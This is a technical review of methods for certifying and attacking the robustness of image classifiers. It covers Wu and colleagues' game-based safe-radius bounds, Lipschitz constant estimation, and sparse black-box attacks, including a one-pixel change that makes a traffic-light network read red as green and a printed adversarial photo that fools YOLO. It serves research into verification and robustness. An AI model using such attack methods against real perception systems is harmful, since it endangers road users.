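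Under L1 and L2, the only points that far from the grid are the centres of the cells. With two or more entries, a boundary that cuts through the region also contains other points, and the condition fails for the grid inputs near them. Under L-infinity, every point halfway between grid values in at least one entry is $\tau/2$ from the grid. A boundary could run exactly along these halfway planes, but a trained network's boundary would do so only by coincidence.

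The two-pixel game doesn't meet the condition. With $d=0.6$ and steps of 0.1, the margin must be at least 4/3 × 0.1, or about 0.133, at all 54 grid inputs. It is only 0.067 at (0.6, 0.2), and the two classes tie at (0.6, 0.3). The true radius of 0.45 does lie in the bracket from 0.4 to 0.5, but the theorem doesn't prove that the bracket contains it.

When the condition holds, the region contains no boundary, and so no error. Both quantities in the bracket then equal the value Wu and colleagues reserve for this case, slightly more than $d$. The theorem can certify that a region is free of errors, but it can't locate an error to within $\rho_\tau$. Their parallel theorem on feature robustness has the same condition and the same limitation.

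A certified region is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the safe radius. According to *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), most sound verifiers can produce only a lower bound. But the abstract of the 2020 paper claims to approximate the safe radius with bounded error, and elsewhere the paper says the method can reach the exact value. The theorem is not enough to support those claims at any fixed step size.

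Both bounds can approach the safe radius as the step size $\tau$ shrinks. If there are no ties within a given distance below the safe radius, the margins there all exceed some positive number, so a small enough $\tau$ satisfies the condition. The certified distance can therefore get arbitrarily close to the safe radius. The distance to the nearest grid error also approaches the safe radius, provided that the nearest errors fill some volume and are not isolated points. However, the theorem does not give the gap between the two bounds at a given step size.

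In the 2018 paper, Wicker and colleagues propose reducing $\tau$ step by step until the search either finds an error or meets the condition for safety. This procedure would never end for a safe image under their own condition on $\ell$, but it does end under the 2020 condition, except in borderline cases such as a tie between classes inside the region without a change of class.

The bound has since reappeared without a correction to this part. A version of Wu and colleagues' 2020 paper, dated 31 May 2019, contains the same condition and bracket. Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, restate the bracket for video, but their formula for choosing the step size uses only the margin at the original input. This condition is weaker than the 2020 one and isn't sufficient. Applied to pixels, it would allow steps of 0.1 for the island network, because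 the grid width of 0.2 is below the certificate of 0.26 at the original image. With $d=0.6$ the grid contains no error, so the bracket would put the safe radius at 0.5 or more, although the true value is 0.26.

### What a grid adds and what it costs

In the two-pixel game, raising pixel 1 by $t$ gives an input with a margin of $0.6-\tfrac43 t$, the smallest of any input at that distance. With steps of 0.1, the required margin is 0.133, which allows $t$ up to 0.35. The grid inputs at distance 0.3 pass and those at 0.4 fail, so the grid certifies a radius of 0.3, counting in whole steps. With steps of 0.01, the same calculation gives a radius of 0.44.

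The next table compares these results with those for a tester who knows only that the constants are at most 4/3, twice their true value. It counts only grid inputs with both pixels between 0 and 1.

| Certificate | Constants of 2/3 (exact) | Constants of 4/3 (loose) |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Grid with steps of 0.1 | 0.3 (23 inputs) | 0.2 (13 inputs) |
| Grid with steps of 0.01 | 0.44 (2,815 inputs) | 0.43 (2,730 inputs) |

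With exact constants, the grid is not worth using here, because its 2,815 queries certify a slightly smaller distance than a single query does. The grid helps when the constants are too large. A single query relies on the constant over the whole distance from the original image, so doubling the constant halves the certified distance. The fine grid measures the margins along the way and relies on the constant only for the last 0.01, so doubling it reduces the certified distance by only 0.01. If the constants were ten times too large, one query would certify 0.045 and the fine grid 0.35.

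A coarse grid can be worse than one query even with loose constants, as the 0.2 in the table shows. It also tests more inputs than necessary near the original image, where margins are large and certificates overlap heavily. A tester could use fewer inputs by spacing them according to their margins, as long as the certificates still covered the region.

The number of grid points increases with the Lipschitz constant, because a larger constant requires smaller steps. Doubling the constant halves the allowed step size, which multiplies the number of grid points by about four for two pixels and by about $2^{784}$, or $10^{236}$, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the constant.

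The full grid for an MNIST digit is too large to check. With steps of 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can take 11 values between 0 and 1, which gives $11^{784}$ grid inputs, or about $10^{816}$. The limit $d$ excludes many of these, but under L1 the condition would usually fail at the first input, the original image. The covering radius is 39.2, so the one-query certificate there would have to be at least 39.2. The adversarial examples that Wicker and colleagues found for MNIST changed 14.1 pixels on average, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so their average L1 distance is at most 14.1. If an image has an error at that distance, its certificate cannot exceed 14.1, so the step size would have to be below about 0.036.

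Smaller steps don't make the problem manageable, whatever the constants are. The original image is itself a grid input, so it must also meet the condition, and its certificate then covers everything within $\rho_\tau$, which under L1 is 392 steps for a digit. The grid proves something new only if the region extends further. A region with a radius of 392 steps in 784 dimensions already contains more than $10^{300}$ grid inputs, regardless of step size.

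Under L-infinity, every point in the region is within half a step of a grid input, so a grid proves more than the single query much sooner. But even a region that extends one step in each direction contains up to $3^{784}$ grid inputs, as many as there are digital images within one grey level of a digit. Under L1, an image whose safe radius is below about 1.5 would need steps smaller than one grey level. The grid would then be finer than the set of digital images, so checking every digital image in the region would take fewer queries and wouldn't require a Lipschitz constant.

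## Computing lower bounds and obtaining the Lipschitz constant

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the safe radius, so a partly random search is enough to find such a bound. A lower bound requires ruling out adversarial examples within that distance, so Wu and colleagues explore the game systematically. They use admissible A* when the players cooperate and alpha-beta pruning when they compete.

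### Admissible A* for the cooperative game

A* is a standard method for finding shortest paths. It keeps a list of the images it has reached and repeatedly *expands* the most promising one, which means trying every move from it and adding the results to the list. The most promising image is the one with the lowest estimated total distance,

$$\|\alpha'-\alpha\|_k + r(\alpha')$$

The first term is the distance from the original image to $\alpha'$. The second is the one-query certificate at $\alpha'$, which is the confidence margin divided by the Lipschitz constants. No error lies closer to $\alpha'$ than this distance. An estimate is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true distance to an error along that branch. If every estimate is admissible, the lowest one on the list is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest grid error. Once the lowest estimate belongs to an error, that error is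 the nearest one.

In the two-pixel game, the original image is (0.2, 0.2), the steps are 0.1, and the nearest grid error under L1 is (0.7, 0.2), at distance 0.5. The estimate, which is the distance covered plus the certificate, is 0.45 at the original image. Raising pixel 1 keeps it at 0.45, because each step adds 0.1 to the distance and lowers the certificate by 0.1. Raising pixel 2 gives 0.5, and lowering either pixel gives 0.6 or more. A* therefore keeps raising pixel 1. After it expands five images, no remaining estimate is below 0.5, which proves that no grid error is nearer.

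This efficiency depends on the Lipschitz constants. If they are too large, the certificates shrink and A* has to expand more images to prove the same thing:

| Constants used | Images expanded to rule out grid errors nearer than 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 5 |
| Twice the exact value | 19 |
| None (certificates set to zero) | 33 |

### Why the estimate fails for L2

Adding the two distances is correct under L1 if no move brings an entry back towards its original value. Under L2 the sum can be too large, because the straight line from the original to an error is shorter than a route with a bend.

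As an example, take ten pixels that all start at 0.2, with steps of 0.1. The network errs only in two tiny regions. To reach the first, nine of the pixels must each rise by one step, which is an L2 distance of 0.3. To reach the second, the tenth pixel must rise by four steps, a distance of 0.4. Suppose the certificate at each image is almost exactly the distance to the nearer region. After two steps towards the first region, the estimate is 0.141 + 0.265 = 0.406. This is more than 0.4, so A* searches along the tenth pixel instead and returns 0.4 as the distance to the nearest error, when the true distance is 0.3.

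The repair is to combine the two terms in the same way as the distance itself, as

$$\big(\|\alpha'-\alpha\|_k^{\,k} + r(\alpha')^k\big)^{1/k}$$

For L-infinity, this becomes the larger of the two terms. The result is admissible if the game forbids moves back towards the original value, and the cooperating players can do just as well without such moves. In the ten-pixel example, the estimate then stays at 0.3 all the way to the nearer region.

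### What exploring to a given depth proves

Wu and colleagues unfold the tree one level at a time. After exploring every node down to some depth without finding an error, they take the distance of the nodes at that depth, rather than the lowest estimate, as their lower bound. They justify this by stating that all nodes on one level are equally far from the original image. That is true for L1 without backward moves, but false for L2, where two steps on one pixel cover $2\tau$ and one step on each of two pixels covers only $\sqrt2\,\tau$. Under L-infinity the two distances are $2\tau$ and $\tau$.

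A correct bound is easy to derive. If no sequence of up to $t$ moves leads to an error, any remaining grid error takes at least $t+1$ steps. These steps cover the least distance under L2 and L-infinity when each changes a different entry. As long as $t$ is smaller than the number of entries, this gives the following bounds, shown with the covering radius (the farthest that any input can be from the grid) for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels:

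| Distance | Bound on the nearest grid error after depth $t$ | After depth 3 | Covering radius for a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $(t+1)\,\tau$ | $4\tau$ | $392\tau$ |
| L2 | $\sqrt{t+1}\,\tau$ | $2\tau$ | $14\tau$ |
| L-infinity | $\tau$ | $\tau$ | $0.5\tau$ |

(The table assumes that 0 and 1 lie on the grid. Otherwise a move that stops at one of these limits can be shorter than $\tau$.)

These are bounds on the distance to the nearest error on the grid. To bound the true safe radius, one has to subtract the covering radius, which is valid only if the certificate at every explored image is at least that large. For a digit under L2, the resulting bound becomes positive only after the search has explored all sequences of 196 moves. Sequences of three moves alone can require about 644 million images.

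Under that condition, the first query already proves that the true safe radius is at least the covering radius. Exploring the grid improves this bound only once the nearest unexplored grid input is more than twice the covering radius away. Under all three distances, this takes a depth equal to the number of entries, which is 784 moves for a digit.

### Alpha-beta pruning for the competitive game

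In the competitive game, the feature player tries to keep errors far away. The value of a feature is the smallest distance among the pixel player's replies, and the value of the game is the largest feature value. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for games such as chess, computes the game's value while skipping replies that cannot affect it.

Suppose an image has three features, sky, trees and grass, with three possible replies to each. The replies in the sky lead to errors at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, so the sky is worth 0.5 to the feature player. The first reply in the trees leads to an error at 0.3. The trees are then worth at most 0.3, which is worse than the sky, so the algorithm skips the other two replies. The replies in the grass lead to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so the value of the game is 0.6. (The pseudocode that Wu and colleagues give leaves out the skipping and evaluates every reply, which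 gives the same value more slowly.)

The largest value found so far is always a lower bound. After checking only the sky, we know that the feature player can keep errors at least 0.5 away. If the search stops at a fixed depth, it uses the distance of the image reached there in place of the final result. If later moves can only increase the distance, this still gives a lower bound, which tends to rise with depth.

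If the game allows backward moves, a later error can be nearer than the image where the search stopped, so the stand-in may be too high. Forbidding these moves takes options away from the pixel player, which may raise the game's value.

The experiments avoid the difficulty by computing a lower bound for each feature separately and taking the largest. Within a single feature, the pixel player never gains by undoing a move. The bound also holds for the full game because the feature player can keep choosing the same feature. In the cat picture, an error confined to the grass takes five changed pixels, and proving this gives a lower bound for the full game, whatever happens in the sky. But the depth bounds and the covering radius still apply, with the number of entries in the feature replacing the number in the image.

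### Where the constant comes from

Drawing conclusions about inputs between grid points requires a Lipschitz constant. Both algorithms can search the grid itself without one, although A* is then much slower. Wu and colleagues assume that the user knows a constant, which need not be tight, and name FastLin, FastLip, CROWN and DeepGO as tools that could provide it.

FastLin, FastLip and CROWN compute lower bounds on the safe radius directly by analysing the network layer by layer, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge requires its full architecture and parameters. A tester who can run these tools therefore has a lower bound before the game begins, and the game is useful only if it improves on that bound. Wu and colleagues argue that it can, because their bounds tighten as the search continues and the other tools' bounds do not.

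DeepGO comes from Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. It computes the range of outputs that a network can produce when some pixels vary freely. For a single pixel varying between $a$ and $b$, it queries the network at both ends and obtains outputs $w(a)$ and $w(b)$. If the output cannot change faster than $K$, its value between the ends is at least

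$$z=\frac{w(a)+w(b)}{2}-\frac{K(b-a)}{2}$$

DeepGO queries the point where this minimum would occur, splits the interval there, and repeats the calculation. It stops when the lowest output observed is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible one. For several pixels, it nests these searches.

Ruan and colleagues describe two ways to obtain $K$. The first multiplies constants derived from the weights of each layer, which requires white-box access. The second uses only queries, and multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring queried points by a safety factor $\eta$ greater than 1. They justify this estimate by arguing that it exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many queries.

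But the search may stop long before then. Suppose the confidence margin is 0.6 at one end of a pixel's range and 0.4 at the other, and $\eta$ is 1.5. The observed slope is 0.2, so $K$ is 0.3 and the formula gives a minimum of 0.35. The lowest observed margin, 0.4, is within $\epsilon=0.05$ of that minimum, the tolerance used in the paper's MNIST experiments, so the search stops after two queries and reports that the pixel is safe. If the true constant is 2, the margin could fall as low as −0.5 between the two ends.

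In those experiments, Ruan and colleagues let eight pixels of a 14 by 14 digit take any value. For one image of a 0, they found that the network's confidence in "0" stays between 74.36% and 99.98%, and called the network "guaranteed to be safe" for those pixels. According to the notes released with their code, they estimated the Lipschitz constant during the search in the MNIST experiments, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

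A later tool, DeepAgn, uses the same estimate and needs only the network's confidence values. Its paper, *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, includes a test of different values of $K$. With $K=0.1$, the tool returned a false safe radius without any warning. It returned the correct radius when $K$ was 1 or above, and larger values only made it slower.

### Why queries cannot confirm a constant

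Two queries can prove that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their confidences differ by 0.3, the constant must be at least 3. But no finite number of queries can prove that a constant is large enough, because the network could change abruptly in a small region between them. In the two-pixel game, one could add a small region of class B where nobody has queried, without changing any answer so far. The smaller that region, the larger the network's constant would be.

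More queries can make a low estimate less likely, given an assumption about how steepness varies across the input space. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) makes such an assumption for CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the safe radius. CLEVER draws random points around an image and computes the gradient of the confidence margin at each. It records the largest gradient in each of 500 batches of 1,024 points, then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, used in extreme value statistics, to these maxima. CLEVER uses the upper end point of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant near the image. The score is the margin divided by this constant, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

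Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances to adversarial examples found by known attacks. A score larger than such a distance cannot be a lower bound. Under L2, this happened for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for up to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. They note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. The score is a respectable estimate, but these cases show that it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

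CLEVER also computes its gradients by backpropagation, which requires the weights. A black-box tester could approximate each gradient by changing one entry at a time, but for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries, the 512,000 gradients would take about 1.6 billion queries. Slopes between pairs of points take far fewer queries, and Weng and colleagues tested an older method that uses them. On one CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, its average "lower bound" was 2.497, although an attack had found errors at an average distance of 0.372. A likely reason is that a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the steepest one, so the slope along it is typically only about 1/55 of the full slope.

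Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He constructed a network that first rounds each input entry to one of a fixed number of levels. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient at random points is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. The rounding hardly changes the network's behaviour, so its adversarial examples remain. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with steep ramps restores one, and that if the ramps are narrow enough, a finite sample will almost certainly miss them.

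Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know about the rounding and can treat it as if it had no effect on the gradient. With this adjustment, rounding no longer inflated the scores. On a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, the average score for random targets fell from 0.356 without rounding to 0.262 with it. This answers the staircase example only for someone who knows about the rounding, so it doesn't help a black-box tester. The score also remains an estimate.

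### Computing the constant from the weights

White-box access removes the problem of unseen regions, but computing the exact constant is still hard. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that this is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended this result to all $L_p$ distances, including L1, L2 and L-infinity, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also list approximating the constant within any fixed factor as NP-hard for three-layer networks. For L1 and L-infinity, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out fast algorithms even for much looser approximations, under a standard assumption about running times.

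Computing the Lipschitz constant can remain hard even with few inputs, because a deep network can divide a single input's range into exponentially many pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21, even with one input.

There are faster methods for special cases. Froese and colleagues show how to compute the L1 constant in polynomial time for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. They also give a randomised approximation algorithm that is practical only when the number of inputs is small. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, found that convexity helps less under L2. Known approximation schemes take time exponential in the number of inputs, and the paper's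 results suggest that the running time of any highly accurate method must depend strongly on that number. Ordinary image classifiers are not convex and have hundreds or thousands of inputs. All of these methods also assume that the weights are known.

### What a loose constant costs

Wu and colleagues reply that the constant need not be tight and that "a loose Lipschitz constant can be computed quite easily". Anyone with the weights can easily compute one by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. The hardness proofs don't apply to this method, because they rule out fast methods that guarantee a result within a certain factor of the true constant, and the product has no such guarantee.

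The product can be far too large, however, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as strongly as it can. Small inaccuracies in the layers' bounds also multiply. Ruan and colleagues bound a layer of sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions) by half the norm of its weight matrix, although a quarter is enough because a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. With ten such layers, the product is 1,024 times larger than necessary. The certificate at the original image would shrink by that factor, as would the steps needed for the grid, and the estimates would give A* almost no guidance.

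Without the weights, a tester cannot establish even a loose constant, because the argument about unseen regions applies to any number, however large. The upper bound on the safe radius is therefore fully black-box, but the lower bound depends on a constant that queries cannot establish. The network's owner could publish a constant without revealing the weights. The tester could then work by queries alone, but would have to trust the owner's figure, since queries could refute it but not confirm it.

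## What the experiments on image classifiers found

The two game papers report upper bounds on the safe radius for thousands of images. Lower bounds take far more work to compute, and the papers report them for only a few images.

### SafeCV against two white-box attacks

Wicker and colleagues drew 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and gave SafeCV about a minute per image to find a change that led to any wrong class. They measured the L0 distance and compared SafeCV with two attacks that need the network's weights. JSMA uses a saliency map, while Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) treats the search as an optimisation problem and follows the gradient towards a small change.

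| Average L0 distance, 2018 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, two variants | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 |

SafeCV's result is between the other two, which is good for a method that doesn't use gradients. But Wicker and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the attacks were tested on different images and separately trained networks. It is also unclear which MNIST network SafeCV attacked, because the main text describes one with two convolutional layers and the appendix lists one with four.

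The CIFAR-10 column also mixes units. According to a footnote, the CW figure counts pixels while the others count entries, of which a colour pixel has three. CW's figure is 5.8 pixels and SafeCV's is 9 entries. Each move in these experiments sets all three entries of a pixel at once, so 9 entries should be close to 3 pixels. That would put SafeCV ahead of CW, although the paper concludes that it is behind. The conclusion makes more sense if the 9 is a pixel count, which is fairly likely because the 2020 paper gives 9.19 pixels for SafeCV on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits have one entry per pixel, so the units agree there and CW is clearly ahead.

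Wicker and colleagues plot the best distance so far, the distance from the current iteration, and the average over the last ten iterations. They treat the search as converging when the average approaches the best distance. However, when an iteration finds no adversarial example, the program returns the previous best one. A search that has stopped finding adversarial examples therefore produces the same plot as one that has reached the optimum.

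Two digits provide better evidence. SafeCV made the network classify a 2 as a 7 and a 6 as a 5 by changing two pixels in each image, in fewer than 50 iterations each. Wicker and colleagues say they confirmed that both results are optimal. Checking this takes little computation, because ruling out every change of a single pixel to black or white requires at most 1,568 queries. The same kind of check isn't feasible for their ImageNet photographs, where the changes ranged from 113 pixels, for a great white shark that VGG16 then labelled a tiger shark, to 287 for a pinwheel.

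### One pixel and a green light

The most alarming result came when Wicker and colleagues tested the network that won the Nexar challenge, a public competition in classifying traffic lights. The competition released more than eighteen thousand dashboard photographs, each labelled as showing a red light, a green light or no light. The winning network was small, with three convolutional layers. Its accuracy was above 90% according to the main text, but the appendix puts the peak on test images at about 87%.

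On 1,000 photographs, SafeCV changed an average of 4.85 of each image's 37,632 entries to get a different classification, and took 0.303 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then searched only for changes that would make the network classify an image as "green". They excluded images already classified that way, and SafeCV succeeded on all 500 that remained, changing an average of 3.23 entries in 0.21 seconds. Each pixel has three entries, so changing a single pixel must often have been enough. In one photograph, changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

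The targeted search needed fewer changes on average than the search for any wrong class, but the two averages cover different images. Any change that turns an answer into "green" also counts as a wrong class, so a good untargeted search should need to change no more than 3.23 entries on average on the targeted search's 500 images. The images that the network classified as green must then have needed an average of about 6.5 or more. On these figures, it is easier to push the network towards "green", the dangerous direction, than away from it.

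SafeCV found some of these single-pixel errors within eight simulated plays. SIFT may have directed the search to vulnerable pixels, or so many pixels may have worked that any search would have found one quickly. The errors are real either way, but they are evidence about a competition entry, not about a car's complete perception system.

### The printed traffic light

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial examples need not worry makers of self-driving cars, because they stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. Wicker and colleagues tried to refute this. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford and altered a photograph until YOLO, a network that detects objects, no longer recognised the lights. They then printed the altered photograph and photographed the print from several distances and angles. YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves and television screens,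 but recognised them correctly in the comparison pictures.

One lasting example refutes the claim that such errors never survive a change of viewpoint, but it doesn't show how often they survive, because the test covered only one altered image and had no success rate. The alteration also set the chosen entries to full brightness, and bright dots probably survive printing better than the faint noise used in many other attacks.

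The test also differs from an attack on a real street, where someone tampering with a traffic light can change only the light. An attacker who edits a photograph can also place a dot in the sky behind the light, and once the photograph is printed, the dot stays in the same position relative to the light from every viewing angle.

Wicker and colleagues attribute the result to SIFT's invariance to scale and rotation. This argument is weak because the invariance applies to SIFT's keypoints, and whether the network repeats its mistake depends on the network.

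### DeepGame's better numbers

The 2020 paper compares DeepGame with CW and the older SafeCV, this time counting pixels throughout. The next table shows its averages beside those from 2018.

| Average L0 distance | MNIST, 2018 | MNIST, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | – | 6.11 | – | 2.86 |
| CW | 8.5 | 7.07 | 5.8 | 3.52 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 27.96 | 9 (stated as entries) | 9.19 |

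DeepGame changed 14% fewer pixels than CW on MNIST and 19% fewer on CIFAR-10, which was impressive at the time for a method that doesn't use gradients. It is unclear how much the game contributed to this result, because Wu and colleagues also used sensitivity groups instead of SIFT and replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a version of A* whose estimates they deliberately inflated.

Multiplying the estimate of the remaining distance by a large constant makes the search favor inputs with a small confidence margin over inputs close to the original, so it moves quickly toward inputs where the network is close to changing its answer. The estimate is then no longer admissible, so the first error found may not be the nearest. Because the multiplier is arbitrary, the search also doesn't need a valid Lipschitz constant.

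This run supports the simpler idea that changing pixels to shrink the confidence margin effectively finds sparse errors in small images. It doesn't test SIFT or the tree search, and it has no bearing on the guarantee.

For this run Wu and colleagues set the step size τ to 1, so a single move turns an entry fully black or white. They also limited the search to 30 changes. An image that needed more would count as a failure, and leaving failures out would lower the averages. The comparison gives running times but no query counts or success rates, and without success rates we can't tell whether or how often this happened.

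SafeCV's MNIST average nearly doubled between the papers, from 14.1 to 27.96. MNIST images have one entry per pixel, so a change of units cannot explain the increase. Chance is also unlikely to explain such a large shift in an average over many images. A more robust network should have raised CW's average too, but that fell from 8.5 to 7.07. The likelier causes are changes in SafeCV's settings, time limit or code version.

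### How far apart the bounds stayed

Wu and colleagues illustrate the lower bounds with individual images. Their main example is an MNIST digit that the network classifies as a 4. After a few iterations, tree search had found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, and A* had reached a lower bound of 0.012.

The upper bound, 2.84, is more than 200 times the lower bound, 0.012. Switching about eight pixels from black to white gives a distance of 2.84. A distance of 0.012 allows a change of three grey levels (out of 256) in one pixel, or of one grey level in nine pixels. Nobody would notice such a change or expect it to affect a decent network. Almost every question a tester might have about this digit concerns distances between the two bounds, so the bounds don't answer it.

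Even 0.012 may be too high, because A* computes it for inputs on the grid. A bound for all inputs requires subtracting the covering radius, which is 14τ for a digit under L2. The appendix gives τ = 1 for the comparison with other tools, but the paper states no τ for the runs that produced the bounds. With τ = 1, the covering radius would be 14 and no positive bound would remain. The bound would stay positive only if τ were below about 0.00086, which is less than a quarter of a grey level.

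A step that small is hard to reconcile with how far the search can get, because at any step size, a positive bound for a digit under L2 would require searching all sequences of 196 moves, which is far from feasible. The published result therefore supports 0.012 as a bound only for grid inputs.

The radius of 0.012 could still be correct for another reason. If the network's confidence margin on the digit is close to 1, a single query certifies that radius as long as the two relevant Lipschitz constants add up to no more than about 83. The certificate would then come from the constants, without any contribution from the game.

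Wu and colleagues also tested how the bounds change with the number of features the search can alter. They divided the same digit into ten features and let the search change two, then more, up to all ten, each time with ten iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features. Allowing more pixels to change cannot move the nearest error farther away, so any rise in the upper bound comes from a worse search rather than a safer network.

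The searches were slow even though the images were small. An A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. In the competitive game, an iteration took seconds to minutes for small features and up to hours for large ones, but it always finished within minutes if the search radius was small enough.

### A ship and a speed limit

For the competitive game, Wu and colleagues computed bounds for each of ten features, grouped by sensitivity, in a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship. After one iteration, the feature that looked most robust had an error at an L2 distance of 2.38. This distance fell to 1.94 after the second iteration and 1.75 after the third, and a different feature looked most robust each time. By the third iteration, the search had therefore found an error in every feature at a distance of 1.75 or less. Restricting an attacker to a tenth of this image offers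 limited protection, and almost none if that tenth is one of the three most sensitive features.

The lower bound for the ship is less certain. The paper first reports that at least one feature is robust at a distance of 0.48, but then that the lower bound for one feature rose from 0.42 to 0.56 in the same three iterations. These are also bounds on the grid. With about 307 entries in a feature, the covering radius is about 8.8τ, so a bound of 0.48 gives some guarantee for all inputs only if τ is below about 0.055.

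The other example is a 48-by-48-pixel image of a German traffic sign with a speed limit of 70. In five of its ten features, changing a single pixel was enough to cause an error, and the most sensitive feature became fragile at an L1 distance of 0.79. Wu and colleagues declare the feature player the winner for this image because, they say, tree search showed at least one feature to be robust. Tree search cannot show that, because it may have missed an error.

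### Running the code again

The closest thing to a replication of the 2018 figures is the SafeCV row in the 2020 paper, by an overlapping group of researchers. Its CIFAR-10 average roughly matches the 2018 average, if that was a pixel count, but its MNIST average does not match.

There is little evidence from outside that group. Someone published a modified copy (a fork) of *SafeCV* on GitHub and wrote that the original code contains many errors and cannot be run, but that the modified version works. They didn't list the errors, but they warned users to install the right version of OpenCV, so some of the problems may come from ageing dependencies. They also gave no measurements, so the fork shows that someone got the program running, but not that it reproduces the published averages.

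The same README describes software that differs from the published algorithm. It lists a plain Monte Carlo search and a Monte Carlo tree search, with a two-player game formulation to come "later". Two cooperating players amount to a single optimiser, which makes this difference less important.

A more interesting difference is that the settings fix how many pixels to change at each step and how many to remove at each "backtracking step", while the 2018 pseudocode has no step that removes pixels. If the experiments used one, SafeCV probably got its small distances in part by first changing too many pixels and then undoing the changes it didn't need. Wicker and colleagues mention a "refinement procedure" in an appendix caption, where they say they left it out to illustrate how the probability map evolves. The pictures with that caption have 572 to 2,553 changed pixels. Different backtracking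 settings would also be a natural explanation for the doubled MNIST average.

All of these results come from a few small networks and standard image datasets, plus some individual photographs. That was normal at the time. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found little diversity in datasets or model types.

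### Sparse attacks in 2026

Research on black-box attacks that change few pixels has since developed separately from the game papers. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces the query-based attacks from an evolutionary search over single pixels in 2019, through reinforcement learning and Bayesian search, to attacks on image segmentation in 2026, and mentions neither game paper. CW is also no longer the obvious white-box baseline, since newer gradient attacks such as σ-zero and PGD0 target sparse changes directly.

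Evaluation methods have also changed. The game papers report an average distance and a running time. Newer papers fix the number of changed pixels and the maximum number of queries, then report how often the attack succeeds. *STROKE* (2026), which covers small parts of an image with simple shapes, describes query efficiency as often the primary bottleneck for black-box attacks. A company that hosts a model can limit or charge for queries, so query efficiency is worth measuring.

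A recent example is the attack in *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses only the network's answer and not its confidences. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies but that differs from the original in many entries. It then restores groups of entries to their original values and keeps each restoration if the answer stays wrong, much like SafeCV's backtracking. Each test takes one query. A planner trained by reinforcement learning sets the size of the groups and the order in which they are tested, because large groups work well early on and small ones later.

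On CIFAR-10, with a fixed target class and at most 1% of the entries changed (about 31 of 3,072, or ten whole pixels), RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images. Two older attacks with the same access, SparseEvo and Pointwise, succeeded on 25% and 0%. On ImageNet, with 0.5% of the entries changed, RLGPA succeeded on 75.5% of images against a ResNet50 network and 73.0% against a vision transformer. The comparison figures were 29.0% and 15.5%.

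DeepGame changed an average of 2.86 pixels on CIFAR-10, far fewer than ten, but its task was easier because it had access to the confidences and any wrong class counted as a success. It would be better compared with other attacks that use confidences, such as Sparse-RS, BruSLeAttack and SA-MOO, which Zhou and colleagues name. On large photographs, the older results don't look especially good even with these advantages. SafeCV's examples on VGG16 changed 113 to 287 pixels, and 0.5% of a 224 by 224 photograph is about 250 pixels.

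The greater weakness is the number of queries. Wu and colleagues don't report it, but their procedure implies a minimum. Ranking the entries of a digit by sensitivity takes at least 784 queries, and each expansion tries at least one move per pixel, so finding an error with six changed pixels takes about 5,500 queries even if A* expands only the nodes on the path to it. For a CIFAR-10 image with three changed entries, the total is about 21,500, because nearly every entry can be both raised and lowered. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so the ranking alone would take that many queries.

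Newer attacks avoid a number of queries that grows with every entry. RLGPA's groups normally each contain about 0.2% of the entries that are still changed, so one pass over all the groups takes at most about 500 queries, whatever the image size. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes SimBA among the attacks that use confidences. SimBA picks a random direction and tries adding or subtracting it, which takes one or two queries per step.

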